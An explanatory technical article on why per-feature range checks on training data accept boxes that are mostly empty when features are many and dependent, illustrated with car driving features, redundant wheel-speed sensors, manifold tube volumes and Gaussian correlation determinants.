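# Why the box of per-feature training ranges is mostly empty in high dimension

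## What does a per-feature range check accept?

A per-feature range check, also called an envelope check, is a simple safeguard for systems that learn from data. An engineer records the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data. The check looks at each feature separately and accepts a new input if every value lies within its recorded range. The accepted inputs form a box, and the training data usually fill only part of it. When there are many features and they depend on one another, that part can be a tiny fraction of the box.

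### Features and designed rewards

A *feature* is a number that describes one aspect of a situation, such as a car's speed or a bearing's temperature. The $d$ features of a situation form a list called its *feature vector*, or *state*, which is a point in a space with $d$ axes.

Features often feed a reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical score, that score is the *reward*, and somebody has to write it. A common form is a weighted sum,

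$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_d\phi_d,$$

where $\phi_j$ is the $j$-th feature and $w_j$ the weight that the designer gives it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this form and treats the weights as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind. In its example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that she expects to meet dirt paths and grass. Her training map contains no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The weight her reward implies for lava therefore isn't evidence of what she wants. Her reward deserves some trust on dirt and grass, because she had them in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) mentions a similar case, a self-driving car whose designer worked out the reward for clear weather.

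Anyone who accepts this needs a way to tell whether a new state resembles the ones the designer considered. A range check is one way, and it works equally well on the inputs of a classifier or a chemical model.

### The box

Write $l_j$ for the lowest training value of feature $j$ and $u_j$ for the highest. The range check accepts a state $x$ if $l_j \le x_j \le u_j$ for every $j$ from 1 to $d$. The set of accepted states is then a product of intervals,

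$$B = [l_1,u_1]\times[l_2,u_2]\times\dots\times[l_d,u_d],$$

which is also how Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, write it. With two features $B$ is a rectangle and with three an ordinary box. With more it is a hyperrectangle, whose sides still run parallel to the feature axes. The word *box* covers all of these.

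The scikit-fingerprints Python library for chemists implements this check as *BoundingBoxADChecker*. The checker's documentation uses a toy training set of three rows: (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1.0, 0.9, 0.8). The ranges are 0.1 to 1.0, 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8, so the checker accepts (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). It rejects (0.0, 0.9, 1.0) because the first number is too low and the last is too high.

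In this training set, the three features rise together from row to row. The state (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) breaks that pattern, but the range check would accept it because each value lies within its feature's range. Three rows are weak evidence of what is normal, but the check would still accept this state if the training set had three thousand rows along the same line.

### Two features of a car

Suppose the training drives for a car record two features, its speed and the sharpness of its turn, which is one divided by the turning radius. Speed ranges from 0 to 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and sharpness ranges from 0, a straight road, to 0.2 per metre, a circle with a radius of 5 metres. The box is a rectangle, 30 wide and 0.2 high. Suppose also that the drivers never let the sideways acceleration exceed 3 m/s², which is typical of a firm but ordinary corner. Sideways acceleration equals speed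 squared times sharpness, so tight turns occur in the data only at low speed.

| Speed | Turning radius | Sideways acceleration | Range check | Within the training drives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 5 m | 1.8 m/s² | accepts | yes |
| 28 m/s | 350 m | 2.2 m/s² | accepts | yes |
| 28 m/s | 5 m | 157 m/s² | accepts | no |
| 33 m/s | 1,000 m | 1.1 m/s² | rejects | no |

A car driving at 28 m/s around a 5-metre circle would undergo about sixteen times the acceleration of gravity, more than any road car can manage. The range check accepts this combination, but it rejects a gentle motorway bend taken slightly above the maximum training speed.

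The distributions of speed alone and of sharpness alone are *marginal distributions*. The *joint distribution* describes how likely each pair of values is. Integrating the joint distribution over sharpness gives the marginal distribution of speed (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). The joint distribution can't be recovered from the marginals, because many joint distributions share the same marginals. Randomly pairing the recorded speeds with the recorded turns would leave both marginals and the box unchanged, although the data would now include motorway speeds on car-park turns. A range check uses only the two end points of each marginal.

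Two features are *independent* if their joint distribution is the product of their marginals, and *dependent* otherwise. *Correlation* measures one kind of dependence. It is the features' covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Speed and turn sharpness are negatively correlated here, since fast driving goes with gentle turns.

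Correlation can also miss a dependence completely. Suppose the log records left turns as negative sharpness, and left and right turns of equal sharpness are equally common at every speed. The correlation is then zero, even though speed limits sharpness as tightly as before. Zero correlation guarantees independence only for some distributions. The best known is the joint Gaussian, the many-feature version of the bell curve.

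The *occupied region* is the part of feature space where the training data lie. A finite set of points has no volume, so the region must be defined by a rule. One rule is to take the smallest region that holds 99% of the probability. For the car, a simpler rule is to include every state within the two ranges whose sideways acceleration is at most 3 m/s². Some other occupied regions have gaps in the middle. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set of cats and dogs in which missing breeds leave "holes" in feature space.

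The *filled fraction* is the volume of the occupied region divided by the volume of the box:

$$f = \frac{\text{volume of occupied region}}{\text{volume of box}}.$$

Below about 3.9 m/s, even the car's sharpest turn stays under the limit, so the occupied region spans the full height of the rectangle and contributes an area of 0.775. Above that speed, the greatest sharpness is 3 divided by the speed squared, and the area under that curve up to 30 m/s is 0.675. The total is 1.45 and the rectangle's area is 6, so the filled fraction is about 24% and the *empty fraction*, $1-f$, is about 76%.

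An *unseen combination* is a state whose features are each within range but which lies outside the occupied region, like the 28 m/s turn on a 5-metre circle. Ecologists encountered such states when they applied models of where a species can live to new places. *Predicting to new environments* (2012) warned that analysts tend to overlook them. *Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) introduced a tool that separates values outside the known range from new combinations within it, and tested it on a model of an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*. At 10,785 points around the world, every climate variable was within the range of the reference data, so a range check would have accepted them all, but 6,617 of them (61%) had distorted correlations. Because these points are real places, the 61% measures how often unseen combinations occur, not how much of the box is empty.

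In one of their tests of reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues included a combination of sensor readings that never occurred in training. Two sensors each report whether a patch of ground is grass, dirt or target, giving six features, and both are always right during training. The test map also contains lava, which one sensor reports as grass and the other as target. Each reading occurred in training, so a range check on the six features would accept the lava.

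### Why engineers use range checks

Per-feature range checks are used mainly because they need little memory and computation. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019), which proposed boxes as monitors for neural networks, calculates how much they need. A box in $d$ dimensions takes $2d$ stored numbers and one pass through the training data to build, and testing a state takes $d$ comparisons of a value with its interval. For 1,000 features, the box takes 2,000 stored numbers, whereas a table of the correlations between every pair of features takes 499,500.

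A range check also needs no model of the data, so nobody has to decide whether the features follow a bell curve or how many clusters they form. New training data can only widen the bounds, so the check is trivial to update and never rejects a state in its training data.

When a state fails the range check, the failed comparison identifies which feature is out of range. If a bearing is hotter than it ever was in training, for example, an engineer knows to inspect the bearing. A method that reduces all the features to a single distance from the training data doesn't identify the feature without further work.

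Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a point inside the box may not resemble the data used to build it, although a point outside certainly differs from those data. Chemists have described a similar problem with models that predict a molecule's properties from numerical descriptors of its structure. The OECD's principles for validating such models call for a defined "domain of applicability", the range of molecules for which the predictions are reliable. In *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) list the bounding box among the simplest ways to define this domain, but warn that it cannot identify empty regions or account for correlation between descriptors.

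Range checks are still in use. By default, the checker in scikit-fingerprints accepts the full training range of every descriptor. A user can tighten it by cutting off extreme percentiles or loosen it by allowing a few violations, but neither option accounts for relations between descriptors. Range checks are also applied to activations, the numbers computed by the units inside a neural network. In 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues fitted separate boxes to clusters of training data, and Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, counted how many activations fell outside their normal range. Hinkamp and colleagues concede that a range check on the data themselves "only finds a limited number of very severe anomalies".

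Engineers also use ranges to define a safety-critical system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may operate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides this definition into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. One example is the smallest turning radius of a car at a given speed. The paper reports that current definitions generally stop at the taxonomy. A definition with only a taxonomy could state the correct limits for speed and turning radius and still admit the 28 m/s turn.

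### What shrinks as features are added

The filled fraction of the box falls exponentially with the number of features, so the empty fraction approaches one. The empty fraction does not grow exponentially, because it cannot exceed one.

In a fleet of $n$ cars, suppose each car has the two features described above and no driver's behaviour affects another's. A state of the fleet lies in the occupied region only if every car's own state does, so the filled fractions multiply, giving $f = 0.2415^n$.

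| Cars | Features | Filled fraction | Empty fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.08% | 99.92% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00007% | 99.99993% |

Between five cars and ten, the empty fraction barely changes, while the filled fraction drops by a factor of about 1,200. The ratio of the box's volume to the occupied region's volume grows exponentially with the number of cars, from about 4 for one car to about 1.5 million for ten.

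The filled fraction falls this steadily because each new car adds its own dependence between speed and turns. Adding the outside temperature would not change the fraction if temperature were unrelated to the driving and the drives covered its range evenly. The fraction also measures only volume and does not give the probability of an error. In this example, a new drive by the same careful drivers never lands in the empty part, however large that part is. A state lands there only when something changes, such as when a sensor malfunctions, a new driver takes over, or a program searches the whole box for a high reward.

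## How much of the box do sensors that measure related things fill?

A malfunctioning sensor can put a car's readings in the empty part of the box, and the size of that part is easy to calculate for wheel-speed sensors. Each wheel has its own sensor, and on a straight road all the wheels turn at nearly the same speed, so any one reading predicts the others well. Suppose every sensor reads between 0 and 30 metres per second during the training drives, and the highest and lowest readings at any moment never differ by more than 0.5 m/s. The range check tests whether each reading is between 0 and 30 m/s, but not whether the readings are within 0.5 m/s of each other.

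With two sensors, the box is a square of 30 by 30, with an area of 900. The occupied region is the thin band along the diagonal where the two readings differ by at most 0.5. The rest of the square consists of two right-angled triangles, one on each side of the band, with legs of 29.5. Together the triangles cover 29.5², or 870.25, which leaves 29.75 for the band, so the band fills 3.3% of the box.

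### The formula for any number of sensors

If we rescale the readings so that each range runs from 0 to 1, the largest difference seen in training becomes $t = 0.5/30 = 1/60$, and the box becomes a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The cube's volume is 1, so the filled fraction is the volume of the occupied region. This equals the probability that $d$ numbers, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, all lie within $t$ of each other. The random draws are only a way of measuring volume, since real wheel speeds are far from independent.

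Suppose first that sensor 1 has the lowest reading, $v$. If $v$ is at most $1-t$, each of the other $d-1$ readings can lie anywhere between $v$ and $v+t$, which gives a volume of $t^{d-1}$ for each value of $v$. Adding these up from $v=0$ to $v=1-t$ gives $(1-t)t^{d-1}$. If $v$ is above $1-t$, the top of the range cuts the interval short, and the other readings have only a length of $1-v$ to share. Those cases add $\int_{1-t}^{1}(1-v)^{d-1}\,dv = t^d/d$. Any of the $d$ sensors could have the lowest reading, so the total is

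$$f = d\left[(1-t)\,t^{d-1} + \frac{t^d}{d}\right] = d\,t^{d-1} - (d-1)\,t^d.$$

Kozdron (2015), in *The Joint Distribution of X(1) and X(n)*, derives a standard statistical result, the probability density of the gap between the highest and lowest of several independent draws. For $d$ independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, the gap $r$ has density $d(d-1)r^{d-2}(1-r)$. Integrating this from 0 to $t$ gives the same formula as above.

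| Sensors | Filled fraction | Volume of the box divided by volume of the occupied region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 3 | 0.082% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 0.0018% | 55,000 |
| 5 | 0.000038% | 2.6 million |

With three wheel sensors, the box is about as empty as it was for the fleet of five cars with ten features. Two wheel speeds almost determine each other, while speed and turn sharpness constrain each other only loosely.

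### A sensor stuck at 12 m/s

Suppose a car with four speed sensors is accelerating when one of them sticks at 12 m/s. When the car reaches 25 m/s, the readings are 25, 25, 25 and 12. All four lie between 0 and 30, so the range check accepts the state. But the gap between the highest and lowest readings is 13 m/s, 26 times the largest gap in training.

The range check will never catch a speed sensor stuck at 12 m/s, because that reading is always within range. A check on the gap between sensors would catch the fault as soon as the car's speed fell below 11.5 m/s or rose above 12.5 m/s. The speeds between those limits make up only a thirtieth of the range.

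A program that averages the four readings would put the speed at 21.75 m/s, which is 3.25 m/s too low. A brake controller might respond as if the fourth wheel were about to lock. On ice that could be correct, because a locking wheel can produce the same four readings when all four sensors are working. An unseen combination of readings shows that the state is unlike the training data, but finding the cause takes more information.

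Carmakers already compare sensors with one another. *Good checking for vehicle wheel speed sensors* (Bechtler, Bhadange and colleagues, 2015), a Bosch patent, describes a controller that decides whether an earlier sensor fault has cleared. The controller compares the fastest wheel reading with the slowest, and the fault stands if they differ by more than a threshold, for which the patent suggests 0.5% to 30%. The fault clears only after the readings have agreed for a set time, such as 0.5 to 5 seconds. A separate test for stuck sensors looks for a signal that stays constant for too long or fails to change when the car turns.

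The patent also covers a fault that a check on the gap would miss. If a mechanic swaps the connections of the left and right front sensors, the controller receives the same numbers in a different order, so the gap doesn't change. The proposed test runs on a bend, where the outer wheels turn faster than the inner ones. It calculates the car's rate of turn from the wheel speeds and compares it with one based on sideways acceleration. If left and right are swapped, the wheel speeds imply a turn in the wrong direction.

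US emission rules distinguish range checks from checks that compare an input with other information. A *rationality check* verifies that an input is accurate within the normal range and "when compared to all other available information", according to the definition reproduced in J. J. Keller's *86.010-2 Definitions* (2025). Under the rule in J. J. Keller's *40 CFR 86.1806-05*, the acceptable range for an input depends on other operating parameters, so it can change with the engine's condition. DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to on-board diagnostics, lists an out-of-range coolant-temperature sensor and one that fails a rationality check as separate faults.

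Comparisons can also build on one another. The method in *Model-Based Sensor Fault Detection for Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2017) first checks the wheel speeds by their deviations. It then uses them to check other measurements of the car's motion, with models that estimate the rate of turn, sideways acceleration and steering wheel angle.

### Each new feature multiplies the filled fraction

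The sensor formula is a special case of a simple rule. Suppose $d$ features fill a fraction $f_d$ of their box, and an engineer adds one more. At each point of the occupied region, the earlier features leave the new one only part of its range. Call that part, as a share of the whole range, $s$. Slicing the enlarged region along the new axis gives

$$f_{d+1} = f_d \times \bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ over the old occupied region. The rule holds for any kind of dependence, including the kinds that correlation misses. If the earlier features always determine the new one to within a share $t$ of its range, the filled fraction shrinks by a factor of about $t$.

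In the example of speed and turn sharpness, $\bar{s}$ was 24%, but at 30 m/s the acceleration limit allowed only 1.7% of the range of turns.

For the wheel sensors, the first few factors are somewhat larger than $t$. The second reading can lie up to $t$ above or below the first, so its factor is nearly $2t$. If the first two readings differ by $r$, the third can be at most $t$ above the lower one and at most $t$ below the higher one, an interval of length $2t-r$. On average $r$ is about $t/2$, so the third sensor's factor is about $1.5t$. The fourth's is about $1.33t$ and the fifth's about $1.25t$. With more sensors the factor approaches $t$, because the existing readings tend to span most of the permitted gap.

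Even loose dependence among many features leaves the box mostly empty. If each of twenty features is restricted to half its range by the values of earlier features, the data fill less than a millionth of the box. A new feature needs to depend on only one earlier feature to reduce the filled fraction. If a bearing's temperature follows the speed of its shaft to within a tenth of the temperature range, adding temperature multiplies the filled fraction by roughly a tenth, however many unrelated features the box contains.

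The filled fraction of the box depends on the width of the permitted interval relative to the whole range, so better data can make the box emptier. Suppose engineers double the range of speeds in the training drives by extending it to 60 m/s, and the sensors still agree to within 0.5 m/s. For five sensors, the occupied region doubles in length but the box becomes 32 times as large, so the filled fraction drops to about a sixteenth of what it was. More precise sensors also reduce the fraction, because they make the occupied region thinner without changing the ranges.

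The filled fraction falls exponentially with the number of features if each new feature's share, the part of its range still open once the earlier features are known, stays below some fixed number smaller than one. If each new feature depends less on the earlier ones than the feature before it did, the shares may approach one fast enough for the filled fraction to level off. For Gaussian data, if each share is measured as the feature's standard deviation given the earlier features divided by its overall standard deviation, the product of the shares is the square root of the determinant of the correlation matrix.

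### From a diagonal to a surface

The limit of 0.5 m/s suits fairly straight driving. In a bend, the difference between the outer and inner wheel speeds is the car's speed times the distance between the wheels, divided by the turning radius. For a car with wheels 1.5 metres apart, driving at 3 m/s around a circle of radius 5 metres, the difference is 0.9 m/s. The careful drivers in the earlier example would produce a difference of at most about 1.2 m/s.

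In a better description of the training data, the left and right sides differ by up to 1.2 m/s, while the two sensors on each side still agree to within 0.5 m/s. This ignores the difference between the front and rear wheels in a bend. The readings from the four sensors then fill about 0.009% of the box, five times the figure for straight driving.

On a straight road, one number, the car's speed, nearly determines all four readings, so the training states lie close to a line. In bends it takes two numbers, the speed and the rate of turn, so the states lie close to a two-dimensional sheet. The box has four dimensions in both cases.

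A *manifold* is a smooth curve, sheet or higher-dimensional equivalent. Its *intrinsic dimension*, $k$, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) gives the example of the curved surface of a cylinder. The surface sits in three-dimensional space, but an angle and a height locate any point on it, so $k=2$.

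The *manifold hypothesis* holds that most real data sets with many features lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. Some theoretical work, including *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025), assumes that the data lie exactly on the manifold. The filled fraction would then be zero whenever the manifold's dimension $k$ is less than the number of features $d$, because the manifold has no volume in the larger space. Liu, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Bounding*, mention the simplest case, in which a point chosen at random in a plane has zero probability of landing on a given line.

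Real sensors have errors, so it makes more sense to include every state within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the surface. The result is a *tube*. Around a curve in three dimensions it looks like a piece of cable, and around a sheet it looks like a thin slab. Its volume is approximately

$$\text{volume of tube} \approx \text{size of surface} \times V(d-k)\,\varepsilon^{\,d-k}.$$

The surface's size is a length if $k=1$, an area if $k=2$, and so on. $V(p)$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $p$ dimensions, which is 2 for $p=1$, $\pi$ for $p=2$ and $4\pi/3$ for $p=3$. At each point of the surface, $k$ directions run along it and $d-k$ lead away from it. A cut through the tube in the $d-k$ directions that lead away is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, with volume $V(d-k)\varepsilon^{d-k}$. Multiplying this volume by the size of the surface adds up the cuts, just as a cable's volume is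 its length times its cross-sectional area.

Harold Hotelling derived the formula for curves in 1939 to solve a problem in significance testing, and Hermann Weyl extended it to higher-dimensional surfaces in a companion paper (Loader, 2018, *The Volume-of-Tubes Formula*). The full formula has extra terms for the ends of a curve and for the edges, corners and curvature of a surface. In flat space these terms involve higher powers of $\varepsilon$, so they matter little when the tube is thin.

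### The diagonal of a cube

Take a cube with sides of length 1, and suppose the data lie in a tube of radius 0.05 around the diagonal from one corner to the opposite one. The diagonal is a line, so $k=1$, and its length is $\sqrt{d}$. The cube's volume is 1, so the filled fraction equals the tube's volume.

| Dimensions | Length of diagonal | Cross-section of tube | Filled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
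| 2 | 1.41 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.0079 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.000031 | 0.000069 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The tube fills 14% of the square and 1.4% of the three-dimensional cube, but only about two parts in 100 billion of the ten-dimensional cube. The fraction falls because the tube's cross-section shrinks by a factor of about 16 billion between two dimensions and ten, while the diagonal's length only slightly more than doubles.

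These figures are slightly too high, because the ends of the tube stick out of the cube near the two corners. The exact figure for the square is 13.6%. Loader's formula also includes a rounded cap at each end of a curve, but here both caps lie entirely outside the cube.

Counting cells gives a cruder estimate without any geometry of balls. Cut each side of the box into $m$ equal intervals, which divides the box into $m^d$ cells. A line touches about $m$ of them, a sheet about $m^2$, and a $k$-dimensional surface about $m^k$. The share of cells touched is therefore about

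$$\frac{m^k}{m^d} = m^{-(d-k)}.$$

With ten intervals per side, the diagonal runs through 10 of the 100 cells in the square, 10 of the 1,000 in the cube, and 10 of the 10 billion in ten dimensions. A line that misses the cells' corners passes through more, but with $m$ intervals per side in $d$ dimensions it never passes through more than $d(m-1)+1$, or 91 cells in the ten-dimensional case, because it can cross each dividing wall only once. Small boxes placed along the line would therefore leave far less empty space than one large box.

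In ten dimensions, the cells on the diagonal have about fifty times the volume of the tube, even though both are 0.1 wide, because a cube's corners extend beyond a ball of the same width. Using cells instead of tubes therefore changes the constant factor, but the exponent is $d-k$ either way.

### Why the exponent is d − k

The exponent is $d-k$ because the data can vary freely along $k$ directions, and each of the remaining $d-k$ directions contributes one small factor. A single wheel sensor reads everything from 0 to 30 m/s in training, so its data fill the entire range. An exponent of $d$ would wrongly give an estimate of about $t$, or one-sixtieth. A second sensor adds the first factor of about $t$, because its reading must stay close to the first sensor's.

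*Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) gives a lower bound with the same exponent. In the symbols used here, the volume of a tube is at least $k!/d!$ times the size of the surface times $\varepsilon^{d-k}$. This bound is far below the estimate when $d$ is large, but it means the volume can't shrink as fast as $\varepsilon^d$ for any surface with $k$ above zero.

The exponent is $d$ when $k=0$, that is, when the training set is a handful of isolated points. If an engineer accepts only states within $\varepsilon$ of one of these points, the accepted volume is the number of points times $V(d)\varepsilon^d$, as long as the balls around them don't overlap.

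Solid objects are at the other extreme, $k=d$, where the exponent is zero and thinness no longer matters. Liu and colleagues fitted boxes to shapes used in computer graphics and measured the false-positive rate, defined as how often a hit on the box misses the object. For single points, it averaged 28.4% for nine flat shapes and 28.5% for nine solid ones, so a third dimension made almost no difference. It rose to 81.7% for three rotating objects with time as a fourth dimension. A box with sides parallel to the axes has to cover every position that a rotating object passes through, and much of that space is empty at any moment. These figures illustrate the effect of shape, but they cover too few objects to establish a trend with dimension.

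Data with a low intrinsic dimension can still fill most of the box if the surface they lie on is large enough. A curve that zigzags across a unit square in strips 0.1 apart is about 10 units long, and a tube of radius 0.05 around it covers nearly the whole square. To fill the ten-dimensional unit cube with a tube of the same radius, the curve would have to be about 155 billion units long, whereas the cube's diagonal is 3.16 units long. A process that depends on one quantity could in principle trace such a curve, but wheel speeds that rise and fall together do not.

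The tube estimate also fails if the surface folds back close to itself. If two stretches of a curve run less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their tubes overlap and the estimate counts the overlap twice. The safe thickness is set by the surface's *reach*, the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) uses the reach to define the tube in which the nearest point is well defined. A circle's reach is its radius, and a straight line's is infinite.

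### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

An engineer with real data does not know $k$ in advance, but she can estimate it by counting the cells that contain data. Halving the cell width should roughly double this count for a curve, quadruple it for a sheet and multiply it by $2^k$ in general. The estimate depends on the cell width. Once the cells are smaller than the sensor errors, the data spread out in all $d$ directions and the estimate rises towards $d$. The wheel speeds from straight driving look one-dimensional with cells 5 m/s wide and can look four-dimensional with cells 0.05 m/s wide. The method also needs enough data, because a cell can be empty for lack of samples.

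Tiwari and colleagues proved that the states a reinforcement-learning agent reaches within a short time from a given starting state concentrate near a manifold of dimension at most $2a+1$, where $a$ is the number of separate actions the agent controls at once. The simulated cheetah in one of their examples has six joints, so its limit is 13. The limit doesn't depend on the number of features in the state, $d$, so adding redundant sensors would raise $d$ without raising the limit.

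The proof assumes an environment without randomness and a very wide two-layer neural network that learns in small steps. To test the limit, the researchers trained agents with a single hidden layer on four simulated robot tasks and estimated the dimension from a sample of the states visited. All four estimates were below $2a+1$ and far below the number of features. The theorem describes only the states near one starting point, not how large or how folded the whole surface is, so the fraction of the box that the surface fills remains unknown even when $k$ is small.

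Another of their experiments used a system with a single action and between 3 and 10 state features. They ran 1,000 randomly chosen neural-network controllers and collected 500,000 states for each estimate. The estimated dimension of the data never exceeded 3, even with ten features. If the surface containing the data is reasonably flat, dividing each of the ten features' ranges into ten intervals would put the data in about a thousand of the 10 billion cells, or one in 10 million.

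The researchers had chosen a system that a suitable sequence of commands can steer from any state to any other, so a controller that could vary its commands freely over time could reach the remaining, empty cells of the box. The neural-network controllers stayed near a thin surface because each one always responded to the same state with the same action, and because they all came from a restricted family.

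## How does correlation set the filled fraction, and when is the fall exponential?

For Gaussian data, the correlations alone determine the filled fraction. States of equal probability density lie on an ellipse, or an ellipsoid for three or more features, and the smallest region that holds 99% of the probability is a solid ellipsoid. *Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013) reports that Francis Galton noticed the ellipses in 1886 in a table of the heights of parents and their children.

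### The ellipsoid and the box that touches it

Measure each feature from its mean, in units of its own standard deviation. A state is then a list of $d$ numbers, $z$. The correlations form a $d \times d$ table with ones on its diagonal, the *correlation matrix* $R$. The ellipsoid of radius $r$ is the set of states with

$$z^\top R^{-1} z \le r^2.$$

The ellipsoid is a ball if the features are uncorrelated, and correlation stretches it in some directions and flattens it in others. Its radius determines how much probability it contains. With two features, a radius of 2.45 contains 95% and a radius of 3.03 contains 99%. With ten features, a radius of 4.82 is needed to contain 99%.

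Multiplying by a matrix scales volumes by the absolute value of its *determinant*, written det. If $A$ is a matrix with $AA^\top = R$, then multiplying every point of a ball of radius $r$ by $A$ produces exactly the ellipsoid above. The ball has volume $V(d)\,r^d$, where $V(d)$ is again the volume of a ball of radius 1, and the absolute value of $\det A$ is $\sqrt{\det R}$. The ellipsoid's volume is therefore $V(d)\,r^d\sqrt{\det R}$.

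The $i$-th coordinate of $Ay$ is the dot product of $y$ with the $i$-th row of $A$. That row has length 1, because its squared length is the $i$-th diagonal entry of $R$. So the coordinate is at most $r$, and it equals $r$ when $y$ has length $r$ and points along the row. The tightest box around the ellipsoid therefore runs from $-r$ to $r$ on every axis, whatever the correlations are, and its volume is $(2r)^d$.

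Dividing one volume by the other gives the filled fraction:

$$f = \frac{V(d)\,r^d\sqrt{\det R}}{(2r)^d} = \frac{V(d)}{2^d}\times\sqrt{\det R}.$$

The first part, $V(d)/2^d$, is the *shape factor*. It depends only on the number of features and would remain even if the features were independent, because a ball doesn't reach the corners of a box. The second part, $\sqrt{\det R}$, is the *dependence factor*. Neither part contains $r$, so the filled fraction is the same whether the occupied region is defined by 95% or 99% of the probability, as long as the box touches the ellipsoid in each case.

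In Galton's data the correlation between the heights of parents and children is 0.46. Friendly and colleagues draw three ellipses around these data, containing 40%, 68% and 95% of the probability. The dependence factor is $\sqrt{1-0.46^2}$, or 0.89, and the shape factor for two features is $\pi/4$, or 0.79, so each ellipse fills 70% of the rectangle around it.

The dependence factor is at most 1 because, by Hadamard's inequality, $\det R$ is at most the product of the diagonal entries of $R$, which are all 1. The inequality holds here because $\det R$ is the product of the $d$ eigenvalues of $R$, which are positive and add up to $d$, the sum of the diagonal. Positive numbers with an average of 1 have a product of at most 1, with equality only if they are all 1. The eigenvalues are all 1 only when every correlation is zero, so for Gaussian data any correlation makes the box emptier.

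### Equal correlations

Suppose every pair of features has the same correlation $\rho$. This happens when one common cause affects all the features equally, as Zhao (2026), in *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity*, notes. The matrix has one large eigenvalue, $1+(d-1)\rho$, for the direction in which all the features rise together. The other $d-1$ eigenvalues are all $1-\rho$. Multiplying them gives

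$$\det R = (1-\rho)^{d-1}\,\bigl(1+(d-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ the filled fraction falls as follows.

| Features | Shape factor | Dependence factor | Filled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.021 | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.000095 | 0.000024% |

With ten features, the ellipsoid is about 9.5 times as long as it is thick, yet it still touches all twenty faces of the box. *Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube* (Shimono, 2026) proves that it touches each face at a single point, whose coordinates come from a column of $R$. At that point, one feature is at the top of its range and each of the others is at 0.9 of its own maximum. Correlation can make the ellipsoid arbitrarily thin without changing the ranges, so the correlation can't be inferred from the ranges. If nine of the features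 are at their averages, the tenth can cover only a third of its range without leaving the ellipsoid, but the range check allows all of it.

Weaker correlations have the same effect but need more features to produce it. Each new feature multiplies the dependence factor by a number that approaches $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 0.32 for $\rho=0.9$ and 0.84 for $\rho=0.3$. With $\rho=0.3$, the dependence factor falls from 8.7% at 20 features to about one part in 8 million at 100.

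The ranges in a real training set don't match the touching box exactly. In a sample of 1,000 Gaussian records, the extremes of each feature lie on average about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, while the 99% ellipsoid for ten features extends to 4.8. The ellipsoid sticks out of the training box, and the filled fraction is higher than the formula gives. The increase is at most a factor of $(4.82/3.24)^{10}$, or about 53, so the ellipsoid for ten features with correlations of 0.9 would still fill no more than about 0.0013% of the box.

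A larger error can come from estimating $R$ with too few records, which makes the box look emptier than it is. Zhao gives the exact average error in the logarithm of the determinant, which depends only on the numbers of records and features. With 100 records, the typical estimate of the dependence factor is 0.79 for ten independent features and about 0.0005 for 50, although the true value is 1 in both cases. With 50 records or fewer, the estimate for 50 features is always zero. An engineer can subtract the average error from the estimated logarithm, but a small determinant from a small sample is not by itself evidence of dependence.

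### Exponential, slower and faster falls

Equal correlations make the dependence factor fall exponentially, but other patterns don't. Shimono uses a standard identity that shows why. Let $m_j$ be the *multiple correlation* of feature $j$, meaning the correlation between that feature and the best linear prediction of it from the earlier features. Adding feature $j$ multiplies the determinant by $1-m_j^2$, so

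$$\sqrt{\det R} = \sqrt{(1-m_2^2)(1-m_3^2)\cdots(1-m_d^2)}.$$

For Gaussian data, $\sqrt{1-m_j^2}$ is the share of feature $j$'s standard deviation that remains once the earlier features are known, so how fast the filled fraction falls depends on how $m_j^2$ changes as features are added.

| $m_j^2$ | Dependence factor | With 10 features | With 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1/2 | $2^{-(d-1)/2}$ | 4.4% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³% |
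| $1/j$ | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 32% | 10% |
| $1/j^2$ | $\sqrt{(d+1)/(2d)}$ | 74% | 71% |

In the last row, the dependence factor never drops below 71% no matter how many features the engineer adds, even though every new feature depends on the earlier ones.

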